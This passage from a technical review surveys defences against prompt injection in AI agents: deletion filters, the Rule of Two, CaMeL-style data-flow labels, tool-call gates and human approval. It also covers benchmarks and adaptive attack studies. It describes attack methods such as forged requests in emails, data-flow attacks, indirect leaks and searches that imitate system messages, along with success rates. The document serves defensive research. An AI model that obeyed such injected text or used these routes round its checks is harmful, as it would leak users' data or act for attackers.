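On Qwen3-8B, the target check alone stopped every standard attack, so those zeros are little evidence that deletion stops attacks. Deletion mainly kept the agent on the user's task. It raised utility under attack by about 10 points in both the Slack and travel environments, because an agent that never reads the forged request doesn't waste steps pursuing it. It also constrained the second model. Without deletion, that model had approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user asked the agent to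 pay a bill.

### Do rules fitted to a benchmark generalise?

A rule that matches the attack tags in *AgentDojo* is bound to do well on its standard attack. Real attackers have no reason to use those tags, so the useful evidence comes from attacks with other wording. Lim and colleagues replayed 389 cases from *AutoDojo* and none succeeded, but they had used four of these cases to develop the rules on addressing the agent and on changed accounts. They also tested two further sets of 144 banking cases each. In the set written to defeat a different defence, two transfers (1.4%) reached the attacker. In the other set, where half of the injection texts were new and the rest used the standard template, none did.

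They also replayed attacks from *PISmith*, which trains its attacking model by reinforcement learning. On GPT-4o mini, only 0.6% succeeded, but utility under attack averaged 26% over the four environments, compared with 61% under the standard attack. This suggests that the deletion rules often missed the new wording, so the agent read the injection and worked towards the attacker's goal until the target check stopped it. The target check generalised better because rewording an email doesn't turn the attacker's address into one that the user named. Both sets of attacks were fixed in advance, so neither shows what an attacker could do by revising the text against SPILLWAY.

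AgentSentry seems to depend less on a benchmark's wording. When Zhang and colleagues stripped the markup around their mechanism-targeted attacks, two of 17 got through, compared with two of 19 with the markup in place. Because AgentSentry checks what caused an action, the phrasing of the cause should matter less, provided the audit question still finds the right passage.

### What removal loses

*AgentDojo* can't measure all the harm that deletion does. Lim and colleagues report that their rules on addressing the agent and on changed accounts match nothing in the benchmark's ordinary data, so those rules couldn't have reduced benign utility there. In real mail, suppliers do change banks, and the changed-account rule would delete a genuine notice along with the new account number. When text addresses the agent, SPILLWAY deletes everything from that clause to the end of the tool result. If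 a tool result contains five emails and the second, from a colleague, includes a friendly line to the assistant, the agent could lose the three emails after it.

Removal can also delete instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, such as the packing instructions in an email. AgentSentry's audit question is worded so that ordinary procedures don't count as attempts at control, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning can still remove steps a task depends on. When they deleted whatever they found with the audit question, without testing whether it had caused the agent's action, they interfered with 21 of 36 harmless workflows. Adding the causal test reduced this to six, still a much higher share than on *AgentDojo*.

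Security reports are difficult for any filter that looks for the wording of attacks. If the user's security team forwards the stranger's email and asks what it was trying to do, the assistant needs to read the forged request to answer. A classifier would probably block the report, and a deletion filter would remove the request. A role probe should not flag the report as long as the model treats the quoted attack as part of the tool result, though Edelman and colleagues didn't test quoted attacks.

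Source code and free text have no format strict enough to keep injections out. A code comment may legitimately tell the reader to run a command, and deleting a line because it resembles an instruction can break the program. Ordinary emails also ask for replies, meetings and files, and any of these requests could prompt a tool call and cause CheckTool to flag the text. SPILLWAY leaves a placeholder where it has removed an instruction, so the agent can tell that something is missing. Without the placeholder, the agent could summarise a damaged email as though it were complete.

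## Can software outside the model limit what an injection does?

If a filter misses the forged request in the stranger's email, the model may believe the user asked it to forward the invoice. The harness can still limit what the model does next. The outcome depends on which tools the assistant has and whether ordinary software checks its tool calls before running them.

### Why assume that the model will be fooled?

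In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of a command before any outside text arrives, so the database can't run that text as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing enforces a line between data and instructions.

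David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that acts on behalf of someone with fewer privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore plan as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

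The prediction that injection may never be solved is the most doubtful part of this argument. ASIDE and Provenance-Aware Transformers represent data and instructions differently inside the model, and both reduce attack success. But the case for containment rests only on the fact that current models sometimes obey injected text.

### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read messages but not send them. David C reports a stricter version, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger can't forward the user's invoices, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

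Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a name to the three conditions for data theft that the Frontier Model Forum also lists: private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
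- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, because it includes actions such as deleting files or paying a bill. Meta's own example is a mail assistant, which a developer could restrict in three ways:

| Properties kept | Restriction | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | A trusted sender forwards a stranger's text, or loses control of their account |
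| A and C | It has no access to real private data | It sends spam |
| A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Its summary is false, or the person approves without reading |

An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

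The restrictions also have to cover indirect routes. A web address can carry stolen data in its text, so Meta's hypothetical travel assistant is allowed to open addresses that a trusted source returned but not ones it wrote itself.

### Two models, one without tools

Removing a property from the whole agent makes it much less useful. Willison's dual-model pattern splits the agent instead. A planning model has the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model with no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them as named variables, so the planner can use a result without seeing what it contains.

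For the mail summary, the planner instructs the software to fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them, and show the result to the user. The forged request reaches only the quarantined model, so it can spoil the summary but can't add a step that sends the invoice.

The pattern is weaker when an action depends on something in the mail. Suppose the user says, "Send the March invoice to the accounts department. Their address is in today's mail." The planner correctly plans to send one email, but the stranger's text causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, so the invoice goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed. *CaMeLoT* (2026) distinguishes attacks on data flow, like this one, which change the values that actions use, from attacks on control flow, which change which actions happen.

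### CaMeL's programs and capabilities

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds protection for data flow. As *CaMeLoT* describes it, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, it might write:

```
emails  = get_mail(day="today")
address = ask_quarantined("accounts department's address", emails)
invoice = find_file("March invoice")
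send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with a record, called a capability, that lists the value's sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call without involving a language model.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on the system. If the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected request can still make the agent send private data in a plausible email. CaMeL can allow or block each email based on where the recipient's address and the attachment came from.

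The program can still leak information indirectly. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks against their own system. The first uses an indirect dependency. For example, if a program fetches a public page only when an invoice exceeds some amount, the page's owner learns something about the invoice from the visit, even though the program sent no private value. In the second, the attacker triggers an error in the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that Python's error handling and flexible types make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

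### The label rule

Systems that track data in this way need a rule for values derived from other values. Let ℓ(*v*) be 1 if the value *v* is trusted and 0 if it isn't. If software or a model computes *v* from *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, then

ℓ(*v*) = min(ℓ(*v*₁), …, ℓ(*v*ₙ))

A derived value therefore carries the least trusted label among its inputs. Confidentiality works similarly. If *R*(*v*) is the set of people who may read *v*, then

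*R*(*v*) = *R*(*v*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*v*ₙ)

so only someone who may read every input may read the result.

Suppose the policy requires a trusted recipient for every outgoing email. In the invoice program, the checks would go as follows:

1. The user's request has label 1, and the emails have label 0 because strangers can write them.
2. The quarantined model derives the address from the planner's question and the emails. Its label is min(1, 0) = 0, whether the address is genuine or the attacker's.
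3. The program tries to send the invoice to that address, and the policy denies the call.
4. The harness shows the user the exact address and attachment. If the user approves, the harness treats that address as trusted for that call only.

If the user had typed the address, it would have label 1 and the system could send the email without asking the user. A second policy could require every recipient to be one of the invoice's permitted readers. If the user had asked only for a summary, the program would have no line that sends anything.

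FIDES, a 2025 system by Costa and colleagues, uses labels for both trust and confidentiality. With a single model, the label rule would interrupt the user as often as Maloyan and Namiot's gate, because everything the model writes after reading a stranger's email would have label 0. FIDES reduces these interruptions by keeping untrusted results in variables and processing them with quarantined models. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, credit it with a formal guarantee of non-interference, which roughly means that changing the untrusted data can't change a protected action.

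### Progent's rules on tool calls

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent around a new planner. Progent, by Shi and colleagues (2025), can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools. Its rules allow or forbid each call based on the tool's name and arguments. A rule might permit `send_email` only when the recipient's address ends in the company's domain.

Software applies the rules, but a language model can write them for each task and widen them as tool results arrive. Progent doesn't track where an argument came from, so the example rule allows a wrong address within the company's domain even if the stranger's email supplied it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers report that it reduced attack success on *AgentDojo* from 39.9% to 1.0%.

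Those attacks were not designed to defeat Progent. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested it against one that was. Their attack presents the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step, in the hope that the model that writes the rules will permit it. They ran the agent three times on the first eight user tasks in each of three *AgentDojo* environments, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules:

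| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The office results don't show whether Progent stops attacks, because the undefended agent also resisted every attack there. In one case the researchers examined, it read the injected command but only answered the user's question. Excluding that environment, the three average attack success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

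The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one overall, possibly because its gentler wording was less persuasive to the agent. The result is therefore weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues used a single attack template and didn't try optimised strings or attacks that use only permitted actions. Their report is not peer-reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds its own security tools on the same approach. Progent's developers had found similar rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, with their own adaptive attacks on GPT-4o.

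### Checking the right source for each argument

A two-level label can be too coarse. A booking agent, for example, has to use flight searches and hotel listings, though both are outside data. Wang, Li and Tian propose AuthGraph, a system that specifies which tool may supply each important argument. A planner that sees only the user's request and the list of tools writes this specification, so injected text can't influence it.

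In AuthGraph's example, a hotel listing contains an instruction to book a particular flight code. The specification requires flight codes to come from the flight search. This code appears only in the hotel results, so the software blocks the booking. On *AgentDojo* with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1% and completed 76% of tasks. It doesn't cover attacks that corrupt the authorised source itself, such as a false entry in the flight search.

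### AGATE's joint check

In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish permission to act from the origin of data. In their example, maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record that the domain's owner can read. The agent may have permission to read the file and update the record, but the value is actually a server credential.

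AGATE checks each call at the harness before it runs:

1. **Authorisation.** The operator's settings must permit the tool, or the host program must have recorded a valid approval. Text in an email, a document or the agent's memory can't grant permission.
2. **Data provenance.** The software keeps fingerprints of text from earlier reads and compares them with the outgoing arguments. A match can block the call even if the tool itself has permission.
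3. **Known dangerous forms.** Fixed rules reject certain commands, such as some that wipe logs.

In one scenario, a planted memory file claimed that the user had approved all future refunds. When the operator had permitted no tools in advance, AGATE denied the refund call because no real approval existed. If the operator has permitted the refund tool in advance, the authorisation check lets the call through, and the data check has to stop it.

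AGATE's data check can fail when the agent rewrites the text. In a mailbox-cleaning task, AGATE denied a call because its arguments matched untrusted content, but the agent rewrote the arguments and then called a simulated tool for permanent deletion. CaMeL's labels would remain after such a rewrite because its interpreter tracks the values themselves. AGATE infers where values came from by matching text, so it can work with an existing harness but can't track how the model transforms text internally.

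Matching also blocks legitimate calls. AGATE denied at least one call in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attribute five of the eight denials to ordinary reuse of file contents and two to false matches on file names. They didn't measure how many tasks still finished.

### Human approval as a security gate

Several of these designs ask a person to decide when the software can't. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tie each approval to the exact action, as Maloyan and Namiot do, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers up to three uses. The operator can change both limits, and a limit of one use would be safer for sending an invoice.

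The harness should also build the approval screen from the tool call itself, because a hijacked model could describe the attacker's address as the accounts department. Even an accurate screen may not help if the attacker's address resembles a real one, or if the user has no way to check it. Meta warns that users may confirm blindly, a problem that grows with the number of requests.

When an agent runs in the background, there may be nobody to answer. AGATE then denies the call and saves it for later review, which is safe but may leave the task unfinished.

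### AttriGuard's comparison runs

AttriGuard avoids most approval requests by testing what caused a tool call. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, ask whether the agent would still make the call if outside text had less power to direct it. AgentSentry also compares repeated runs, but it first has to find and delete the suspect passage. AttriGuard rewrites all the outside text:

1. The agent reads the original emails and proposes forwarding the invoice.
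2. A second model rewrites the emails. It turns structured data into prose and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The harness gives the agent's model the user's request, its actual earlier actions and the rewritten emails, and asks for the next step again.
4. If the same call appears, the harness runs the original. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still serves the user's request. If the tool no longer appears, the harness blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

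He and colleagues define the control effect of outside text on a call *c* as

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c* | *H*) − log *p*(*c* | *H*⁰)

where *H* is the real context and *H*⁰ is an ideal version in which outside text supplies facts but no direction. A large value means that the outside text drove the call. Hosted models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call survives the rewriting.

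The rewritten emails are for checking only. The agent keeps working from the originals because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues made GPT-4.1 mini work from the rewritten text alone, benign utility was 61.8%, compared with 70.6% under the normal design.

### Comparison with 13 other defences

He and colleagues compared AttriGuard with 13 defences on *AgentDojo*. They tested ten that need no training on two models, each under four fixed attacks. The table shows a selection of the results on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack columns average the four attacks, and the times come from runs under one of them:

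| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 11 |
| Spotlighting | 56.5% | 41.6% | 18.3% | 13 |
| PIGuard | 34.8% | 13.2% | 0.9% | 7 |
| PromptArmor | 54.4% | 51.6% | 0.5% | 21 |
| MELON | 54.4% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 17 |
| IPIGuard | 73.9% | 66.6% | 3.4% | 103 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 42.5% | 0% | 165 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 52.3% | 0% | 32 |

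MELON is another detector, and IPIGuard plans the order of tool calls in advance. Only CaMeL and AttriGuard stopped every attack on both models. IPIGuard completed more tasks than the undefended agent, partly because Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the time and a fixed plan made this less likely. Benign utility therefore reflects more than how much a defence hinders the agent's work.

The other three defences change the model through training. On Llama-3.3-70B, Meta-SecAlign let through 0.8% of attacks but completed 78.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.3% for AttriGuard. Developers can combine Meta-SecAlign with AttriGuard. On the smaller Llama-3-8B, StruQ, SecAlign and AttriGuard all stopped every attack, but AttriGuard completed more ordinary tasks than the other two.

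He and colleagues then gave an attacking model a description of each defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases:

| Defence | Adaptive attack success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adaptive attack success, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 41.0% |
| MELON | 82.0% | not tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | not tested | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 9.8% |

Raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't increase the attack success rate against AttriGuard on Gemini. All the successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker could reduce the command to a hint that more information was available there, which made visiting the site look like a reasonable part of the task.

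AttriGuard's low rates are promising, but its own developers ran the test, and they didn't try the adaptive attack on CaMeL. In this test they also used a stronger level of rewriting than in the main comparison, so the utility figures above come from a slightly different configuration. On GPT-4.1 mini, the stronger level lowered benign utility by about three points.

### How many tasks the agents still complete

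The remaining published figures vary widely, even for the same design:

| Design | Agent model | Tasks completed, without → with defence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | 84% → 77% | CaMeL's developers, as cited by Narisetty and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% → 37.0% | He and colleagues |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o mini | 48% with defence | Wang, Li and Tian |
| FIDES | Not stated | About 25% with defence | Wang, Li and Tian |
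| Progent | GPT-4o mini | 64% with defence | Wang, Li and Tian |
| AuthGraph | GPT-4o mini | 69% with defence | Wang, Li and Tian |
| AttriGuard | Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% → 54.4% | He and colleagues |

CaMeL lost 7 points on o3, a reasoning model, and about 20 on the two models that He and colleagues used. CaMeL requires the model to write a whole program before seeing any data, which is hard, so stronger models may lose less. The FIDES figure is a brief second-hand estimate, so it is a poor basis for rejecting the design. The rows from Wang, Li and Tian also come from the developers of a competing system.

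### What still gets through

**False information can lead to a permitted action.** If the approved address book contains the attacker's address, a source check allows the email. An injection can also do harm without any tool call, for example by making the assistant report that a supplier has cancelled an order. CaMeL, AuthGraph and AttriGuard leave such text-only attacks out of scope.

**A wrong policy or label gives false assurance.** These systems usually trust whatever the user types, including text pasted from a malicious page. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if its label was mistakenly left out. AGATE's recipient check can accept a call with several addresses if one matches a permitted target, without checking that the others are allowed.

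**Some tasks depend on what the agent reads.** A user may ask the assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The planner can write that condition in advance, but the sender's text still determines whether the meeting is added and what the entry contains. The label rule would require approval for every such entry. If the user says "complete the to-do list in this file", the planner can't determine in advance which tools it will need, and anyone who can edit the file can add tasks.

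Partial delegation is easier to contain. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's author can control which of them gets the email, but a fixed plan still prevents the agent from emailing anyone else. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks driven by untrusted content the deepest open problem for these designs.

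### Adoption in products

Vendors' published advice relies more on permissions and approvals than on tracking individual values. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and that they must verify on whose behalf it acts. Meta prefers ordinary software guardrails and human approval for current uses, though the agents in its examples are hypothetical.

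Prototypes suggest that adding a gate to an existing agent is feasible. Progent's proxy doesn't require changes inside the agent, and AGATE has adapters for DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw. In AGATE's tests, however, only the DeepSeek adapter could block calls, while the other two only recorded problems.

Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for Pro, Max and Team plans. In that mode, the agent can take many actions without asking the user first, so the product's automatic checks matter more.

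## How is the strength of a defence tested?

An attack success rate depends on the test as well as the defence. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported that 1.9% of attacks succeeded against their 70B model on *AgentDojo*, using the attack texts supplied with the benchmark. Nasr and colleagues attacked the same model on the same benchmark, but kept revising their attack texts when they failed, and succeeded 96% of the time.

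### One tool call or a whole task

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is the simpler of the two benchmarks that recur in research on defences. Each case consists of a user's request and the result returned by the tool that answers it. In one case, the user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and the review text is the attacker's instruction to book an appointment. Combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions gives 1,054 cases.

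The test assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, so the model only has to produce the next step. If that step calls the attacker's tool, the attack succeeds. Data theft takes two calls, one to fetch the data and one to email it, so GPT-4 generates a made-up result for the first call to let the test continue. The main score excludes runs in which the model's output was unusable.

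Counting a single call takes little compute and isolates the model's reaction to the injected text. But it doesn't measure whether the agent would have finished the user's task, so a defence that makes the agent useless could still get a perfect score.

*AgentDojo* runs the whole task in a simulated environment, such as an office with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. For the mail example, a tester would supply three things:

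1. a user task, which is the request for a summary and a function that checks the summary;
2. an injection task, which is the attacker's goal and a function that checks whether the invoice went to the attacker's address;
3. an injection point, which is a placeholder in the stranger's email for the attack text.

Both functions are ordinary code that inspects the environment after the run. The developers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. Running the whole task matters because some attacker goals take up to 20 steps, and a hijacked agent can fail halfway. A full run also shows how the defence affects the user's work.

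*AgentDojo* has grown from 629 attacked cases in 2024 to 949, entirely because the number of attacker goals in its office environment rose from 6 to 14. Office cases, which are the hardest to attack, went from 38% of the total to 59%. In *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attacks averaged 11.1% success in the office environment and 53.7% in banking. Given that paper's averages for the four environments, the change in the mix of cases alone would lower the overall attack success rate from 26% to 21%.

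### What is wrong with the old benchmarks

**Tests often reuse the same attack wording.** *InjecAgent*'s stronger setting puts the same sentence before every injected instruction, and most studies that use *AgentDojo* run one of a few supplied templates. Developers can train a model on such wording or write a filter for it, as SPILLWAY does with its rule for *AgentDojo*'s attack tags. *AgentDojo* said in 2024 that its attacks weren't meant to be a fixed set, and it made new ones easy to add.

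The fixed prompts in the InjecAgent benchmark now succeed too rarely to rank current models. When Chen, Chen and colleagues ran them against four such models, between 0% and 3.6% succeeded. After their software revised the prompts, 33% to 90% did.

**The tasks are too easy.** The best models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of *AgentDojo*'s ordinary tasks, but Qwen3.6-27B completed 89.7% in Meta-SecAlign's tests. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 60 user tasks and 560 attacked cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it adds longer workflows, plans that must change partway through, and outside instructions that help the user. A defence that ignores every instruction in a tool result would fail tasks that depend on those helpful instructions. *AutoDojo* classes only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 user requests as fully specified. It also cites Li and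 colleagues' finding that CaMeL let through no attacks on AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks.

**A single-session test can miss an injection that persists.** *Bad Memory* (2026) planted instructions in files that an agent reads again later. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the injection and refused to act on it, but left it for the user to delete, so the instruction was still there for the next session. In a single-session test, this would count as a success for the defence.

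No single benchmark has replaced the two older benchmarks. *AutoDojo* generates new attacks against each defended agent, and *MetaPI* (2026) builds injection tests out of ordinary agent benchmarks. *AutoPI* (2026) keeps *AgentDojo*'s tasks but replaces its fixed templates with an attacker that varies its technique. Its successful attacks against Qwen3.6-35B covered 31 of 34 known techniques, compared with at most 22 for each of three other adaptive attackers. Broad coverage is useful to a defender because a defence can otherwise score well by blocking one popular technique. Damianakis and Psounis found that spoofing was much more common in a live competition than in attack templates overall, which suggests that benchmarks undersample the techniques attackers choose.

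### Static and adaptive testing

A static test replays a fixed list of attack texts. An adaptive test lets the attacker use knowledge of the defence, or see each failure and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) ran both on browsing agents, with 1,024 tasks per model and up to 64 attempts at each. The last two columns split the adaptive results by whether the attacker wanted a false answer or a change in an application:

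| Model | Fixed text | Adaptive | Adaptive, false answer | Adaptive, changed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5 when tested on fixed text, but under adaptive attack it fails three times as often. Some of the rise must come from giving the attacker 64 tries instead of one, and the comparison doesn't separate that from the effect of revising the text.

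Static tests can also exaggerate progress. *SIR* (2026) attacked agents that operate a computer through its screen. One fixed, hand-written injection succeeded 16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 4% against Opus 4.8 and never against Gemini 3.5 Flash. An adaptive attacker succeeded 54%, 24% and 28% of the time. Between the two Opus versions, the success rate fell by three quarters for the fixed injection but by just over half for the adaptive attacker.

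### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues made the case for adaptive testing in October 2025 by attacking twelve published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero. Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks. The other ten protect against injection:

- **Prompting:** spotlighting and repeated requests.
- **Training:** StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
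- **Filters:** ProtectAI's classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Hidden checks:** DataSentinel, which tests whether suspect text stops a model from repeating a secret key, and MELON, which reruns the agent with a different task and looks for the same tool calls.

Nasr and colleagues' attacks all repeat the same steps. They propose some texts, score how close each came to working, keep the best, and propose again. The proposals come from gradient methods such as GCG, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, a language model that rewrites the most promising texts up to 800 times per case (the search method), or people. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the method that seemed most likely to beat it.

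Success exceeded 90% against most of the twelve. Reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case they tried, mostly by imitating system messages, which is the forgery that StruQ's reserved tokens are meant to prevent. The search results on 80 *AgentDojo* cases show how much the underlying model matters:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
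|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeated request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, results from the fixed attack show no difference between any defence and no defence. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47% on the same model, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. They expect a larger search budget to close such gaps, which is plausible but untested, and they note that results vary a lot between runs of the search.

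A defence may also make an attack slower without preventing it. The median successful search took 14 queries against plain Llama-3.3-70B and 37 against its Meta-SecAlign version. Search also succeeded more often with knowledge of the defence, beating MELON on Llama-3.3-70B 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description.

The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000. Both people and the search attacked 29 combinations of case, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%, but this compares a large group of people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

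Two choices by Nasr and colleagues limit what their study shows. They gave the attackers more feedback than a stranger sending an email would get, including the filters' confidence scores. They also left out CaMeL, IPIGuard and other designs that fix a plan before reading outside data, because attacks on most of the chosen test cases were bound to fail against those designs. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or filters alone, but little evidence about limits enforced outside the model. Tests of those limits, such as Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent, have so far used much weaker adaptive attacks.

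### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, has held the largest tests that use human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early contest, which included attacks by the user, such as persuading an assistant to disclose another patient's records. Gray Swan's later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena covers only attacks through text planted in outside data. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers are partners.

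Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report the first results. In one of 41 scenarios, the attacker uses a fake marketing email to try to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

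Those rates look low beside Nasr and colleagues' figures, partly because Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, so someone who breaks a scenario on the hundredth try adds 99 failures. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, presumably the ones that looked promising, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The share of scenarios that at least one participant broke would be higher still.

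The contestants saw the conversation so far and knew which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That claim seems too strong, because the average also includes careless and inexperienced attempts, and most of the models ran with their written reasoning switched off.

Rerunning the contest with new scenarios keeps it from becoming outdated. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026 and describes a new three-week bug bounty against complete commercial agents. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models and publishes only a few of the rest. A developer could train on the attacks it receives, so a later score on them wouldn't be independent evidence.

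### How many attempts does the attacker get?

If each of *N* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 1%, that chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and about 63% after 100.

Real attempts aren't independent, because cases differ. Suppose one assistant in ten falls for a stranger's email 10% of the time, and the other nine never do. The average is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each assistant, only about 10% of the assistants have fallen for one. If case *i* has its own probability *p*ᵢ, the expected share of cases broken after *N* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ. This is never more than 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the average of the *p*ᵢ.

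*Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested an attacking model on GPT-5.6 Sol after training it only against the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The attacking model broke 2.9% of AgentDyn cases at the first attempt and 7.3% within ten attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have broken about 25% within ten.

An attacker that learns, however, can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because *p* rises as the attacker improves. Against GPT-5.6 Terra itself, an attacking model's success rate within ten attempts rose from 6.1% to 45.0% after more training. The formula also doesn't account for a defender who blocks a sender after the first suspicious email.

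The number of attempts the victim sees may not matter much. Anyone who can buy the same assistant can test attacks on their own copy and send only the text that worked. An attacker can also send one message to each of many people. If each message has a 1% chance of success, sending it to 10,000 people will hijack 100 assistants on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

A test with too few trials cannot rule out a substantial attack success rate. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku in 20 attempts at each position of the injected text, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate at each position still extends to 16.1%.

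### What counts as success

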